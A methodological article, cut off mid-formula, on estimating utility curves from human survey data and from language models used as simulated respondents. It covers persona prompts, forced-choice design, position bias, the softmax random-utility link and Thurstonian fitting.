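# Using language models as simulated respondents to estimate human value curves

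## What a value curve is and why language models are asked to supply one

A value curve shows how much different amounts of a good, such as income, years of life or lives saved, are worth to a person. Economists call it a utility function. Its shape matters for policy because judging a tax that takes $100 from a rich household and gives $80 to a poor one requires some view of how much more a dollar is worth to the poor household. Economists have long estimated the shape by watching what people choose or by asking them how they feel. Since 2023, some researchers have put such questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and drawn curves from the answers. It is not yet known whether those curves describe people or only reflect the models' training.

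A pay rise of $5,000 a year can mean a repaired car and an end to the overdraft for someone who earns $20,000, while someone who earns $200,000 may hardly notice it. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns. Each further unit adds less value than the one before, so the curve rises steeply at first and then more gently (a concave curve, in mathematical terms). Curvature is how fast the value of a further unit falls as the quantity grows. Almost everyone accepts that the curve for income bends, but people disagree about how much.

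### Logarithmic and power curves

The simplest candidate is the logarithmic curve:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

N is the quantity, a stretches the curve and b shifts it up or down, but neither a nor b changes how the curve bends. One more unit is worth about a/N, so it is worth about half as much to someone who already has twice as much. Every doubling adds the same amount, a ln(2), so going from $20,000 to $40,000 is worth as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007) point out in *The Marginal Utility of Income* that, on this curve, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone on $10,000 as to someone on $100,000. They also note that Bernoulli made this assumption in 1738, when he invented the mathematical idea of utility, and that Dalton made it again in 1920, when he pioneered the measurement of inequality.

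The logarithm fixes the curvature at one value. Economists who want to estimate the curvature instead of assuming it use the power family:

u(y) = (y^(1−ρ) − 1) / (1 − ρ), with u(y) = ln(y) when ρ = 1

Here y is income and ρ (rho) sets the curvature. When income rises by 1%, the value of a further dollar falls by about ρ%. Economists who study gambles call ρ relative risk aversion. When ρ is 0 the curve is a straight line, and when ρ is 1 it is the logarithm. Each doubling of income is worth 2^(1−ρ) times the doubling before it, as shown below.

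| ρ | Worth of the next doubling, as a multiple of the last | Worth of an extra dollar at $10,000, as a multiple of its worth at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.26 | 0.84 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 |

Small differences in ρ matter a good deal when incomes are far apart. When ρ is 1, the curve is logarithmic and has no ceiling, so enough doublings of income will take a person to any level of value. When ρ is above 1, value approaches a ceiling. All the doublings a person could ever have add up to no more than twice the value of the first if ρ is 2, and about six times if ρ is 1.26. These curves still never go completely flat, so a true plateau, where more money adds nothing, lies outside the power family.

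### Three ways of measuring a curve in people

One way to measure the curvature is to ask people about gambles. Suppose a coin toss will fix a person's income for life at $80,000 a year for heads or $20,000 for tails, and we ask for the lowest certain income she would accept instead. If her curve is a straight line, she will say $50,000, the average of the two. If it is logarithmic, she will say $40,000, and if ρ is 2, $32,000. Assuming people choose the option with the highest expected utility, the further her answer falls below the average, the greater the curvature.

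Choices between sure outcomes look simpler but reveal less. Nearly everybody prefers $40,000 to $20,000, and a linear value curve accounts for that choice as well as a logarithmic one does. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, gives the general argument that if some function reproduces a person's choices, so does any increasing transformation of it. The choices therefore show how a person ranks the outcomes, but not how far apart they are in value. Measuring those distances requires a further assumption. One approach is to assume that some other good is worth the same to everyone. If a small gain in life expectancy is worth as much to one person as to another, and the first would pay $500 for it and the second $1,000, then a dollar is worth about half as much to the second. Another approach is a random utility model, which treats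 each option's value as partly random, so that how often a person picks one option over another reveals the size of the gap in value between them. This works only to the extent that the assumed form of the randomness is right.

The remaining method uses ratings instead of choices. People rate their wellbeing, typically from 0 to 10, and researchers compare the ratings of people on different incomes. This also assumes that a step from 4 to 5 means as much as a step from 8 to 9, and means the same to different people. Layard and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that a person's rating correlates with a friend's rating of how happy they are and with activity in the relevant areas of the brain, and that low ratings predict that people will quit jobs and leave marriages. This evidence shows that the ratings carry information about wellbeing, but it does not show that the steps are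 equal.

The methods measure different things, so their results can differ even when each is applied correctly. Choices between gambles also depend on how a person feels about risk itself. Hammitt calls the step from risk aversion to the value of income "logically flawed", because someone who picks the gamble with the highest expected utility also picks the one with the highest value of any increasing function of expected utility, and an observer cannot tell from her choices which of these functions is her wellbeing. The welfare theorists Matthew Adler and John Broome avoid this problem by assuming that people are neutral towards risk in wellbeing, and anyone who accepts that assumption can infer wellbeing from gambles. Layard and colleagues object on more practical grounds that choices reflect how people expect to feel, that these forecasts are often wrong, and that estimates of ρ from choices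 under risk range from 0 to 10 or higher.

Anyone checking a simulated curve against a human one should derive both from the same kind of question. A model's choices between sure sums could differ from people's happiness ratings even if the model imitated people perfectly.

### What people's ratings show about income

Layard and colleagues fitted the power family to six surveys that together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, with about 212,000 observations. They converted every happiness or satisfaction answer to a scale from 0 to 10 and used household income as the quantity. They controlled for age, sex, education, marital status and employment. They also controlled for the country and year of the survey, so that a national habit of giving cheerful answers would not distort the result. The six estimates of ρ fell between 1.19 and 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26.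 They then tested whether people compress the upper part of the scale, which would make the curve look more bent than it is. They found a small effect and lowered the combined estimate to 1.24.

Measured this way, the human curve for income bends slightly more than a logarithm. The agreement between six quite different surveys is impressive, though all six rest on the same assumption about the scale. The estimate also describes only the middle of the income range, because the researchers limited the sample to people aged 30 to 55 and dropped the 5% at each end whose incomes were furthest from what their circumstances predicted. *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013) compared rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within countries, and also found a roughly straight line between wellbeing and the logarithm of income, with no income above which the relationship stopped.

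Others think the benefit of more income does run out, and part of the disagreement comes from confusing two measures: life satisfaction, which is how a person judges her life as a whole, and emotional wellbeing, which is how she feels from day to day. *Higher income is associated with greater life satisfaction, and more stress* (Akkiraju and Rao, 2025) reports that most studies find life satisfaction still rising with household income well beyond $200,000, though one found that it fell past a personal income of $105,000. Its own analysis of 2.05 million US adults found that stress became less common as income rose to about $63,000 and more common above that. *Subjective well-being, happiness and income*, a study from the French statistics office INSEE, finds that even life satisfaction stops rising with income, at €30,000 in France, €40,000 in Germany and €45,000 in the UK, with only partial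 satiation in Australia and the United States.

The better-known dispute is about emotions. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that emotional wellbeing rose with the logarithm of income up to about $75,000 a year and then stopped rising. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used more than a million real-time reports of people's feelings and found the slope as steep above $80,000 as below it. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalyzed the real-time data with Barbara Mellers, and concluded in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) that the flattening is real but occurs only among the least happy 20% of people. The 2010 plateau appeared partly because the study used yes-or-no questions, which give happy people no way to report that they have become happier.

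That apparent settlement did not last long. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that the joint paper had taken its $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it, and that its method allowed happiness to jump at the threshold, which makes little sense. Another economist, Bennedsen, searched for the best-fitting threshold and found a plateau from about $200,000. Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, reanalysed the same data from 33,391 US adults, but required the two parts of the line to meet at the threshold. The plateau at $200,000 disappeared. A doubling of income was associated with a rise in wellbeing of about 0.08 of a standard deviation below $200,000 and about 0.06 above it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With the two parts joined, the best-fitting threshold moved to about $500,000,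 where only one income bracket remains to support any conclusion. Killingsworth has meanwhile extended his comparison to the very wealthy, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires* reports that happiness kept rising among them too.

The logarithm is therefore a fair approximation over the incomes most people live on. The real-time data contain three brackets above $200,000, and whether the logarithm still fits there depends on how one draws a line through them. These results concern income, and there is no obvious reason why the value of lives saved or years of health should follow a curve with the same shape.

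### How a language model becomes a respondent

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Developers first train it to predict each next token in an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the start of a questionnaire, it might fill in an answer or invent more questions. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, which produces a post-trained model, the kind the public uses in chatbots.

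Either kind can act as a simulated respondent, a language model that answers a survey in place of a person. Researchers often add a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as someone with stated characteristics. Economists mostly know the idea from *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023). Horton released the first draft in January 2023, with experiments on now-obsolete versions of GPT-3, and called the simulated subject *Homo silicus*. The name plays on *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. Economists give this agent resources and preferences, then solve equations to work out how it would behave in various situations. Researchers can study a language model in the same way by running a simulation instead.

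By 2023, researchers were exploring whether language models could stand in for human subjects. Aher and colleagues had simulated human subjects with language models in 2022, and *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, a marketing paper, cites three more works from 2023: one on simulating samples of people for political research, one on using GPT for market research, and one on whether models can replace human participants.

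One experiment by Horton and colleagues shows the procedure. In 1986 Kahneman and others had asked people about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 on the morning after a storm, and about 82% called it unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave the story to GPT-4 with six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and four new prices between $16 and $100, and collected 100 answers for each combination. Larger increases were judged more harshly, and personas on the right were more lenient, as one would expect of people. But in about half of the combinations all 100 answers were identical, which would be unlikely among 100 real people with the same politics. A simulated group's answers can therefore shift in the same direction as people's but vary too little, which is a problem for any method that infers the size of a difference from how often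 the answers vary.

A persona also changes whose preferences the question is about. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models for their own preferences. They described two states of the world, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only A or B as an answer. They gave 23 models comparisons among 500 outcomes and treated the choices as evidence about the models' own values. They used the same procedure to have one model answer as each of more than 30 political figures and parties.

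The two purposes call for different checks. A study of a model's own preferences mainly has to establish that the model chooses consistently, since there is no human answer for it to get wrong. When the model stands in for a person, its answers can be consistent and still be wrong. Horton and colleagues say explicitly that they want to use models to understand people. Their experiments also show why asking a model questions without giving it a persona is a poor way to do this. In a game where a player divides money, the models' choices followed whichever motive the prompt supplied, whether fairness, efficiency or self-interest. Without such an instruction, some models chose the largest total and others tended to choose selfishly. A value curve from a model given no persona could therefore depend on which model is used, and it is not guaranteed to match an average person's.

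### Why researchers want the answers

The most obvious reason to use language models is cost. The polling firm Gallup collected the data that Akkiraju and Rao analysed by questioning 1,000 US adults a day for ten years, with response rates of 9% and 12% on its two survey tracks. Horton and colleagues ran their experiments on language models in minutes for very little money.

The difference is especially large for value curves, because they need so many questions. Forty quantities make 780 pairs, or 1,560 questions if each pair appears in both orders, and few volunteers would answer that many for one good, let alone ten. Human respondents also have only one income at a time, so most of the happiness surveys build the curve from different people, who differ in much besides income. With a persona prompt, a researcher can change only the imagined person's salary and keep the rest of the description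 fixed, though the model may not change its answer as that person would.

Horton and colleagues recommend using simulation in pilot studies to try out wordings, explore a wide range of conditions cheaply and work out how large a human sample the real study needs. Researchers would then confirm the findings with human data. All three authors disclose on the first page that they have a financial stake in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the code and documentation for their simulations.

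### Two readings of a simulated curve

The more hopeful reading is that the model has absorbed human valuations from text. Horton and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. The model could learn from everyday writing, in which people haggle, review what they bought and weigh job offers. Their example of haggling comes from the Book of Proverbs, where a buyer disparages the goods and then boasts of the bargain. The model could also learn from published social science, which reports diminishing returns as a finding. Both sources have gaps, because people choose what to write about themselves, journals choose what to publish, and developers choose what goes into the training data, often without disclosing how.

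Alternatively, the model may produce a tidy curve of its own. It could have picked the curve up from published research, since economists have been writing down logarithmic utility for nearly three centuries, and a model could reproduce the formula without having learned how a cleaner or a dentist values another $1,000. Post-training might also change the answers, because developers reward the model for behaving like a good assistant, which doesn't have a person's expenses, such as rent. Or the model may treat large numbers in much the same way whatever they count, so that going from 10 to 100 is the same step for dollars as for lives.

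Mazeika and colleagues found that logarithmic curves often fit the models' choices very well, and they maintain that the models' values go beyond repeating their training data. They also found that more capable models have more similar preferences, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. That text could equally have passed on what people care about or a shared habit in handling numbers.

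Both explanations predict a logarithmic shape, so finding one does not distinguish between them. Better evidence would come from comparing the exact curvature with a human estimate from the same kind of question, measuring how the curvature varies across goods and kinds of people, and testing whether it changes when the question is reworded or the options are reordered.

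## Putting the questions to a model

Before questioning a model, a researcher has to decide whose preference to ask for, whether to ask for a choice or a rating, and whether the options are certain or risky. Smaller decisions include whether the model may reason before it answers, how many times to repeat each question, and which option to list first. Any of these decisions can change the fitted curve, and a poor one can usually be detected in the data.

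### Whose preference to ask for

Mazeika and colleagues added a single line, such as "You are Joe Biden", to turn their standard question into one about a politician. To simulate ordinary citizens, they wrote longer profiles from US census records, with details such as age, occupation, household income and state of residence. A prompt can also ask the model about a person instead of telling it to be that person. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) uses prompts that tell the model to answer questions about a described user. One version asks only which preference the description states, which is a simple way to check that the model has processed the description.

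If a curve is meant to describe people, the prompt needs a persona that includes whatever should change the answer, above all income. A missing persona can be hard to spot, because the answers may look more human without it. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) had models rate how likely they were to buy personal care products, and compared the ratings with 9,300 human responses from 57 surveys. When they removed all demographic details from the prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the spread of its ratings came very close to the human spread, scoring 0.91 where 1 means identical. But the model became much worse at predicting which products people liked more. Its correlation with the human averages fell from 92% to 50% of the highest value that the noise in the human data allows. For a value curve, a similar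 warning sign would be answers that barely change with the persona's salary.

### Choices, ratings and free text

Ratings need far fewer questions than pairwise choices, but models use rating scales badly. When Maier and colleagues asked for a number from 1 to 5, the models mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while most people had answered 4 or 5. The similarity to the human distribution was only 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for Gemini. Maier and colleagues describe the 3 as a "safe" answer, and earlier studies had also found models giving the typical response far too often. The occasional 2s and 4s still ranked the products fairly well, but a value curve built from these ratings would mostly show where the model switches from one whole number to the next.

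The format of the scale also matters. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of retirement attitudes, found that asking for any number from 0 to 100 gave a different distribution from offering eleven fixed values, and that asking for any number worked better.

Maier and colleagues address this by having the model write a short statement of how likely it is to buy the product. A separate embedding model converts the statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The closer the answer is to a reference statement, the more probability the corresponding rating receives. This method raised the similarity to 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for Gemini, and also improved the product rankings.

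Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested the embedding method and found it less accurate than direct ratings by Claude and GPT-4o, which were 87% and 83% accurate. Vera Pichardo still sees an advantage in the method's independence, since the model that writes the answer no longer scores it. The errors in the models' ratings had about a quarter of the variance of the errors in the embedding method, and this hardly changed when GPT-4o rated text that Claude had written. A further difficulty for value curves is that the reference statements determine how far apart the points on the scale are, so whoever writes them also partly decides how much the curve bends.

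The main reason to prefer forced choices is that they avoid the scale altogether, but they leave no room for indifference. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. The models gave one of these answers in between 48% and 100% of comparisons. In an experiment in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o valued human lives equally across nationalities when it could give a neutral answer, but its choices produced a ranking of countries when it could not.

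How much this harms a fitted curve depends on what an indifferent model does when it has to answer. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) analyses this problem for choosers in general. If an indifferent chooser follows some rule, such as always favouring the safer option, the rule biases the fitted weights. If it effectively tosses a fair coin, the weights are not biased in either direction. Offering a neutral answer on a sample of the questions shows how many of the forced answers reflect a real preference, but offering it on every question may leave too few usable choices.

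### Sure outcomes or gambles

Choices between guaranteed outcomes keep attitudes to risk out of the measurement. But a choice between two sums of money shows only which one is preferred, so the researcher has to compare different goods, for example by offering a choice between a car and various sums of money, and find the sum at which the choice changes. If the model picks the same option every time for nearly every pair, the pairs are too easy, and the shape of the curve will depend mostly on the statistical assumptions.

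Gambles make the model weigh amounts of a single good against each other, but the resulting curve also reflects the model's attitude to risk and any trouble it has with probabilities. Including some gambles that are better than their alternatives in every respect is a sensible check, because a model that rejects them isn't responding to the amounts.

### From scores to choice probabilities

At each step a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities:

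P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

Here u_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. τ (tau) is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B removes the sum and leaves a simple relation:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = (u_A − u_B) / τ

At temperature 1, a model whose score for A is 1 higher than its score for B chooses A 73% of the time, or 88% if the gap is 2. Close to temperature 0, it chooses the higher-scoring option every time, so its choices show which option scores higher but not by how much.

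Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this rule is exactly a random utility model. Suppose the model picks the option with the highest total u_i + τε_i, where u_i is the option's score and ε_i is a random shock scaled by τ. The shocks are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. For a fixed value of ε_i, the probability that option i wins is the product of the probabilities that each other option has a lower total. Averaging this product over the distribution of ε_i gives the softmax formula.

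The economist Daniel McFadden set out the same choice model for people in 1972. Economists have to infer people's values from their choices, but a researcher can read the scores directly from a single pass of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Companies that keep their models closed usually hide the scores, so the researcher has to ask the same question many times and estimate the scores from how often each answer comes up.

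The equivalence holds for any scores, including those of a model that always answers A, so it can't establish that a model has preferences. It also applies only within one prompt, so a model can score $10,000 one way against a car and quite differently against a holiday. The randomness doesn't resemble human hesitation, because the researcher sets it. Doubling the temperature halves every log-odds gap without changing their ratios. Researchers therefore have to test whether a single value curve lies behind the answers.

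### The portfolio experiment

Buchanan and Foster tested this with investment choices. Each question offered two portfolios, described only by their expected annual return and standard deviation (how widely the returns vary), and the model had to answer with a single letter. Returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%, which gave 170 portfolios. Every pair appeared a second time with the labels swapped. The prompt contained no persona, so the results describe the models' default behaviour rather than any investor's.

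All twelve models answered without reasoning first. Seven had open weights: two Gemma models from Google, two Llama 3.1 models from Meta, two Qwen 3 models from Alibaba, and Ministral 3 from Mistral. The five closed models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Buchanan and Foster gave each model six consistency tests, scored from 0 to 1.

| Test | What it requires | Scores across the twelve models |
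|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability goes to the letters on offer | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to win | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and less risk is more likely to win | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves, the preference passes through indifference | 1.00 for all |
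| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models responded sensibly to returns and risks, but much less sensibly to the layout of the question. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, which means that when the two portfolios were the same, they put almost all the probability on one letter. That costs an investor nothing, since both letters lead to the same portfolio. The failures of independence are more troubling for a value curve. On a single comparison, a score of 0.5 means that the third portfolio changed the odds between the first two by a factor of three. The order of preference was fairly stable, but the strength of preference was not, and a random utility model uses that strength to measure how far apart options are in utility.

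A stricter test raises the same concern. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, questioned seven open-weight models about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If each option has a single value plus independent random noise, and A beats B 70% of the time while B beats C 80% of the time, then A must beat C at least 80% of the time. Every model broke this rule more than chance allows on every task, even when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and the order of the options fixed. They suggest that a model's answers mix several consistent rankings. Buchanan and Foster's transitivity test checks only which option wins, so a model can pass it and still fail this one.

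To measure the attitude to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted a quadratic value function:

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. β (beta) is positive for a chooser who avoids risk, zero for one who cares only about the expected return, and negative for one who seeks risk. A second parameter, κ (kappa), says how strongly a difference in V moves the scores. All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 for the Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral. Take a choice between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 30%. The fitted values imply that Qwen would take the second and Ministral the first.

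The differences between models are less certain than the direction they share. Rewording the question lowered Ministral's β from 0.011 to 0.004. Presenting the same numbers in a compact table lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.009 to 0.0002, which makes it almost indifferent to risk. Changing the format can therefore affect β more than changing the model. The quadratic function also has a peak, so it can only approximate a curve that keeps rising, such as the logarithm. With Ministral's original β, the value of a return starts to fall once the return passes about 44%.

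In the last part of the study, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a risk attitude they had chosen. For each practice question, they calculated the score gap implied by the target β and adjusted the model's weights to bring its actual gap closer to that value. Extra terms in the training penalised the model for favouring a label or reacting to irrelevant options. On new portfolio questions, the model with a target of 0.0001 had an estimated β of 0.000087, and the model with a target of 0.0045 had one of 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors both are just outside. The misses are still very small. Reflexivity rose to about 0.99 in both models.

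This shows that the method can recover a known answer. It also shows that training alone can produce a smooth and consistent risk attitude, so consistency by itself is no evidence that a curve came from people.

### Direct and reasoned answers

A direct answer takes little compute, and in an open-weight model it gives the full answer probabilities at once. But the first token may not match what the model would go on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) and *Look at the Text* (2024) documented such mismatches in earlier chat models. According to the review in *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), they are more common in models that are worse at following instructions. A low completeness score is the sign to look for. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, put about a quarter of its probability on tokens that were neither A nor B.

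Letting a model reason before it answers can make its answers more consistent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built 100 ladders of seven outcomes each, in which every step strengthened whatever made the outcome worth choosing. They compared every step with the same 30 statements and counted the ladders on which the model's preference never fell from one step to the next. With reasoning, the share of such ladders rose from 25% to 58% for GPT-5.4 Nano, from 54% to 74% for Mini and from 41% to 59% for the full model. The test is strict, since one lost comparison out of twenty at any step is enough to fail a ladder, but the improvement at all three sizes is hard to dismiss.

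However, when Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain themselves before choosing, position bias (the estimated bonus for being option A) grew in size in all four and also changed direction in one. Reasoning can also strengthen a model's response to the portfolios themselves, so the fairest comparison divides the bonus by κ. For Llama 3.1 8B, with the risk term held fixed, being option A was worth about 4.5 percentage points of return in direct answers and about 14 after reasoning. With reasoning, the fitted β fell by nearly half in Llama and Ministral but rose by about a quarter in Gemma 2 and Qwen.

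When a model writes a paragraph arguing for option B before giving its final letter, that letter is almost certain to be B, so its probability is a poor measure of how close the choice was. To measure that, the researcher has to generate the whole answer several times, including the argument, and count how often the model reaches each conclusion.

### How many repetitions

An open-weight model answering directly needs only one pass per question and order, because its answer probabilities can be read from the output. Closed models have to be sampled repeatedly. Buchanan and Foster asked them each estimation question 20 times in each order, and some of the test questions up to 50 times. Mazeika and colleagues asked ten times at temperature 1, and found that the fitted values for GPT-4o depended more on the number of repetitions than on the temperature.

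With ten answers to an evenly balanced question, the measured share has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Twenty answers reduce this to 11, and a hundred to 5. Unanimous answers are especially easy to overinterpret. Twenty answers of A in a row are compatible with a true probability as low as 86% or as high as 99.9%, which imply very different utility gaps in a random utility model. It is therefore better to ask every question a moderate number of times, then use the remaining budget on the pairs that came out close, where each extra answer adds more information.

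Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 is pointless because most of the answers will be identical. Repetitions only show how much one model's answers to the same prompt vary, so variation between people has to come from different personas.

### Which option comes first

Models often choose an option because of its position or label. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. In their example, GPT-4o chooses between money and a car, with the options presented in both orders. At $10,000 it takes the money both times, and at $1,000 it takes the car. At $3,000 it answers A both times, as if it had no preference and A were its default. Claude 3.5 Sonnet defaulted to B in the same way. Averaging over the two orders counts these answers as a 50–50 split, and across many models it markedly improved predictions of choices not used in the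 fitting.

Buchanan and Foster's results partly agree. Position mattered most when the options were close in value. It decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio was better in every respect, 14% of those that required trading return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios to which the fitted function assigned equal value.

But a default answer at $3,000 shows only that the car's value is near $3,000, and it could still be somewhat higher or lower. The bias is worst in these close comparisons, which also contribute most to a curve. The better fit from averaging doesn't show that the model is indifferent, because averaging would also improve the fit if the model had a preference too weak to overcome its tendency to pick the first option.

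Averaging the choice frequencies can distort the gaps. Suppose option X should score 1 higher than option Y, and the label A adds 2 to the score of whichever option carries it. X then wins 95% of the time when labeled A and 27% when labeled B. The average is 61%, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.45. A true lead of 5 would come out as 3.7. The small gap loses more than half its size and the large one about a quarter, which can change the shape of the curve.

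Buchanan and Foster avoid this by subtracting the A-minus-B score gap in the swapped order from the gap in the original order and halving the result. This cancels the bonus exactly if it is the same in both orders. With sampled choices, they include a constant for the label A in the fit, which assumes the same bonus for every pair. That assumption is shaky, because in their own data the bonus varied with how close the portfolios were, and for Qwen 3 8B it favoured A in one selection of questions and B in another.

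Other experiments suggest that position can change a measured preference substantially. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines tests in which mostly older models chose between two texts. The share of choices for the first text ranged from 11% to 92% across 27 runs. Excluding the items that position decided shifted the measured preference by 14.5 percentage points on average, and by as much as 42. The question format can also affect the direction of the bias. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first-listed option when restating its view openly and towards the last-listed one in yes-or-no questions and forced choices, though order hardly mattered for the other models tested.

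Correcting for position does not make a model's answers resemble human ones, either. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that once such biases were adjusted for, earlier models' answers to US census questions looked more like random picks than like the answers of any human population.

### A protocol

1. Write the personas, including income, and ask the model to restate the key facts. Put a sample of the questions without a persona as well, for comparison.
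2. Choose the quantities and set them against another good or a gamble, so that the preferred option changes somewhere within the range.
3. Use forced choices between A and B. Prepare at least two other wordings before looking at any results.
4. Ask every question in both orders. Add some pairs of identical options and some in which one option is better in every respect.
5. With an open-weight model, record the scores for both letters, counting every token that stands for the same letter. With a closed model, set the temperature to 1, start a new session for each question and ask 20 times in each order. Then add repetitions for the close pairs.
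6. Correct for position using the score gaps where they are available. Otherwise include a term for position in the fit, and check whether it varies with the closeness of the options.
7. Repeat a sample of the questions with written reasoning, and another with a neutral answer on offer.
8. Report the exact model version, the prompts, the share of invalid answers and the share of pairs that position decided. Do not fit a curve if the model often picks the plainly worse option, or if its preferences reverse when the wording changes.

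## Turning choices into a curve

Once the model has answered, the researcher has a choice share for every pair of outcomes in the questions. To turn these shares into value curves, Mazeika and colleagues first estimate a separate value for each outcome, without assuming how value depends on quantity. They then check whether the values for each good follow a logarithmic curve. Other researchers assume a formula for value from the start and fit it to the choices, which takes less data but makes it harder to notice if the formula is wrong.

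### Choosing what to compare

Mazeika and colleagues describe each outcome as N units of some good X, such as the lives of people from a particular country, or a particular person's wellbeing measured in quality-adjusted life years (one unit is a year in full health). They ask about each pair of outcomes ten times in each order at temperature 1, and use the share of the 20 answers that favour each outcome as the data for the fit.

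Ten goods at ten quantities each make 100 outcomes and 4,950 pairs, or 99,000 answers. Many of those answers would be wasted on pairs where the choice is obvious, so Mazeika and colleagues choose the pairs as they go:

1. Pair the outcomes at random so that each appears in two comparisons, ask the model about those pairs, and fit a first set of values.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, look for those in the closest 10% by fitted value and the lowest 20% by number of earlier comparisons.
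3. Ask about up to 500 of them. If too few qualify, relax both limits, and if that is not enough, add random pairs.
4. Refit the values and repeat.

With K outcomes, the procedure stops after about 2K log₂(K) pairs. For the 500 outcomes in their main experiments, that was 8,965 of 124,750 possible pairs, and for the 100 outcomes above it would be about 1,330. The saving shrinks as the set gets smaller, so 40 quantities of one good would still need about 425 of their 780 pairs.

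Mazeika and colleagues report that this selection gives more accurate values than the same number of random pairs. But early mistakes influence later questions, because an outcome that starts in the wrong place is compared with the wrong neighbours. The random pairs give some protection against this. Mazeika and colleagues also describe an optional last step that fills in unasked pairs with the fit's confident predictions. This step is probably best skipped when estimating curvature, since the extra answers contain no new information about the model.

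When the set is small enough, a researcher can avoid the problem by asking about every pair. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) put all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios to a language model ten times each, which took 102,960 calls. The adaptive rule would have used about a fifth of those pairs.

The wording of the outcomes also needs care, because "You receive $10,000" describes a gain without saying what the person already has. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their outcomes depend on an unstated baseline, which may differ between models. The baseline strongly affects the shape of the curve. Suppose someone with an income of $50,000 values total income logarithmically. For her, a gain of $10,000 is worth about nine times as much as a gain of $1,000, so her curve for gains of this size is nearly straight. If the curve were instead logarithmic in the gain itself, every tenfold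 increase in the gain would add the same amount of value. A researcher who wants a curve for income should therefore write outcomes that state the person's total income.

### From choice shares to values

Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which each outcome's value varies from one answer to the next according to a normal distribution (a bell curve). The model picks whichever outcome has the higher value on that occasion. If the two values vary independently, the difference between them also follows a normal distribution, and x wins whenever the difference is above zero. This gives the formula

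P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μx and μy are the average values of the two outcomes, and σx² and σy² are their variances, which measure how much each value varies. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%.

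Suppose the model chooses x over y in 84% of its answers and each variance is 0.5. The variances add up to 1, so the square root of their sum is also 1. Since 84% of the bell curve lies below 1, x is worth one unit more than y. If each variance were 2, the square root would be 2, and the same 84% would mean that x is worth two units more.

With many outcomes, no set of values will reproduce every share exactly, so a computer searches for the values that come closest. A standard measure of the mismatch, used for example in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025), is

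L = −Σ [p ln(P) + (1 − p) ln(1 − P)]

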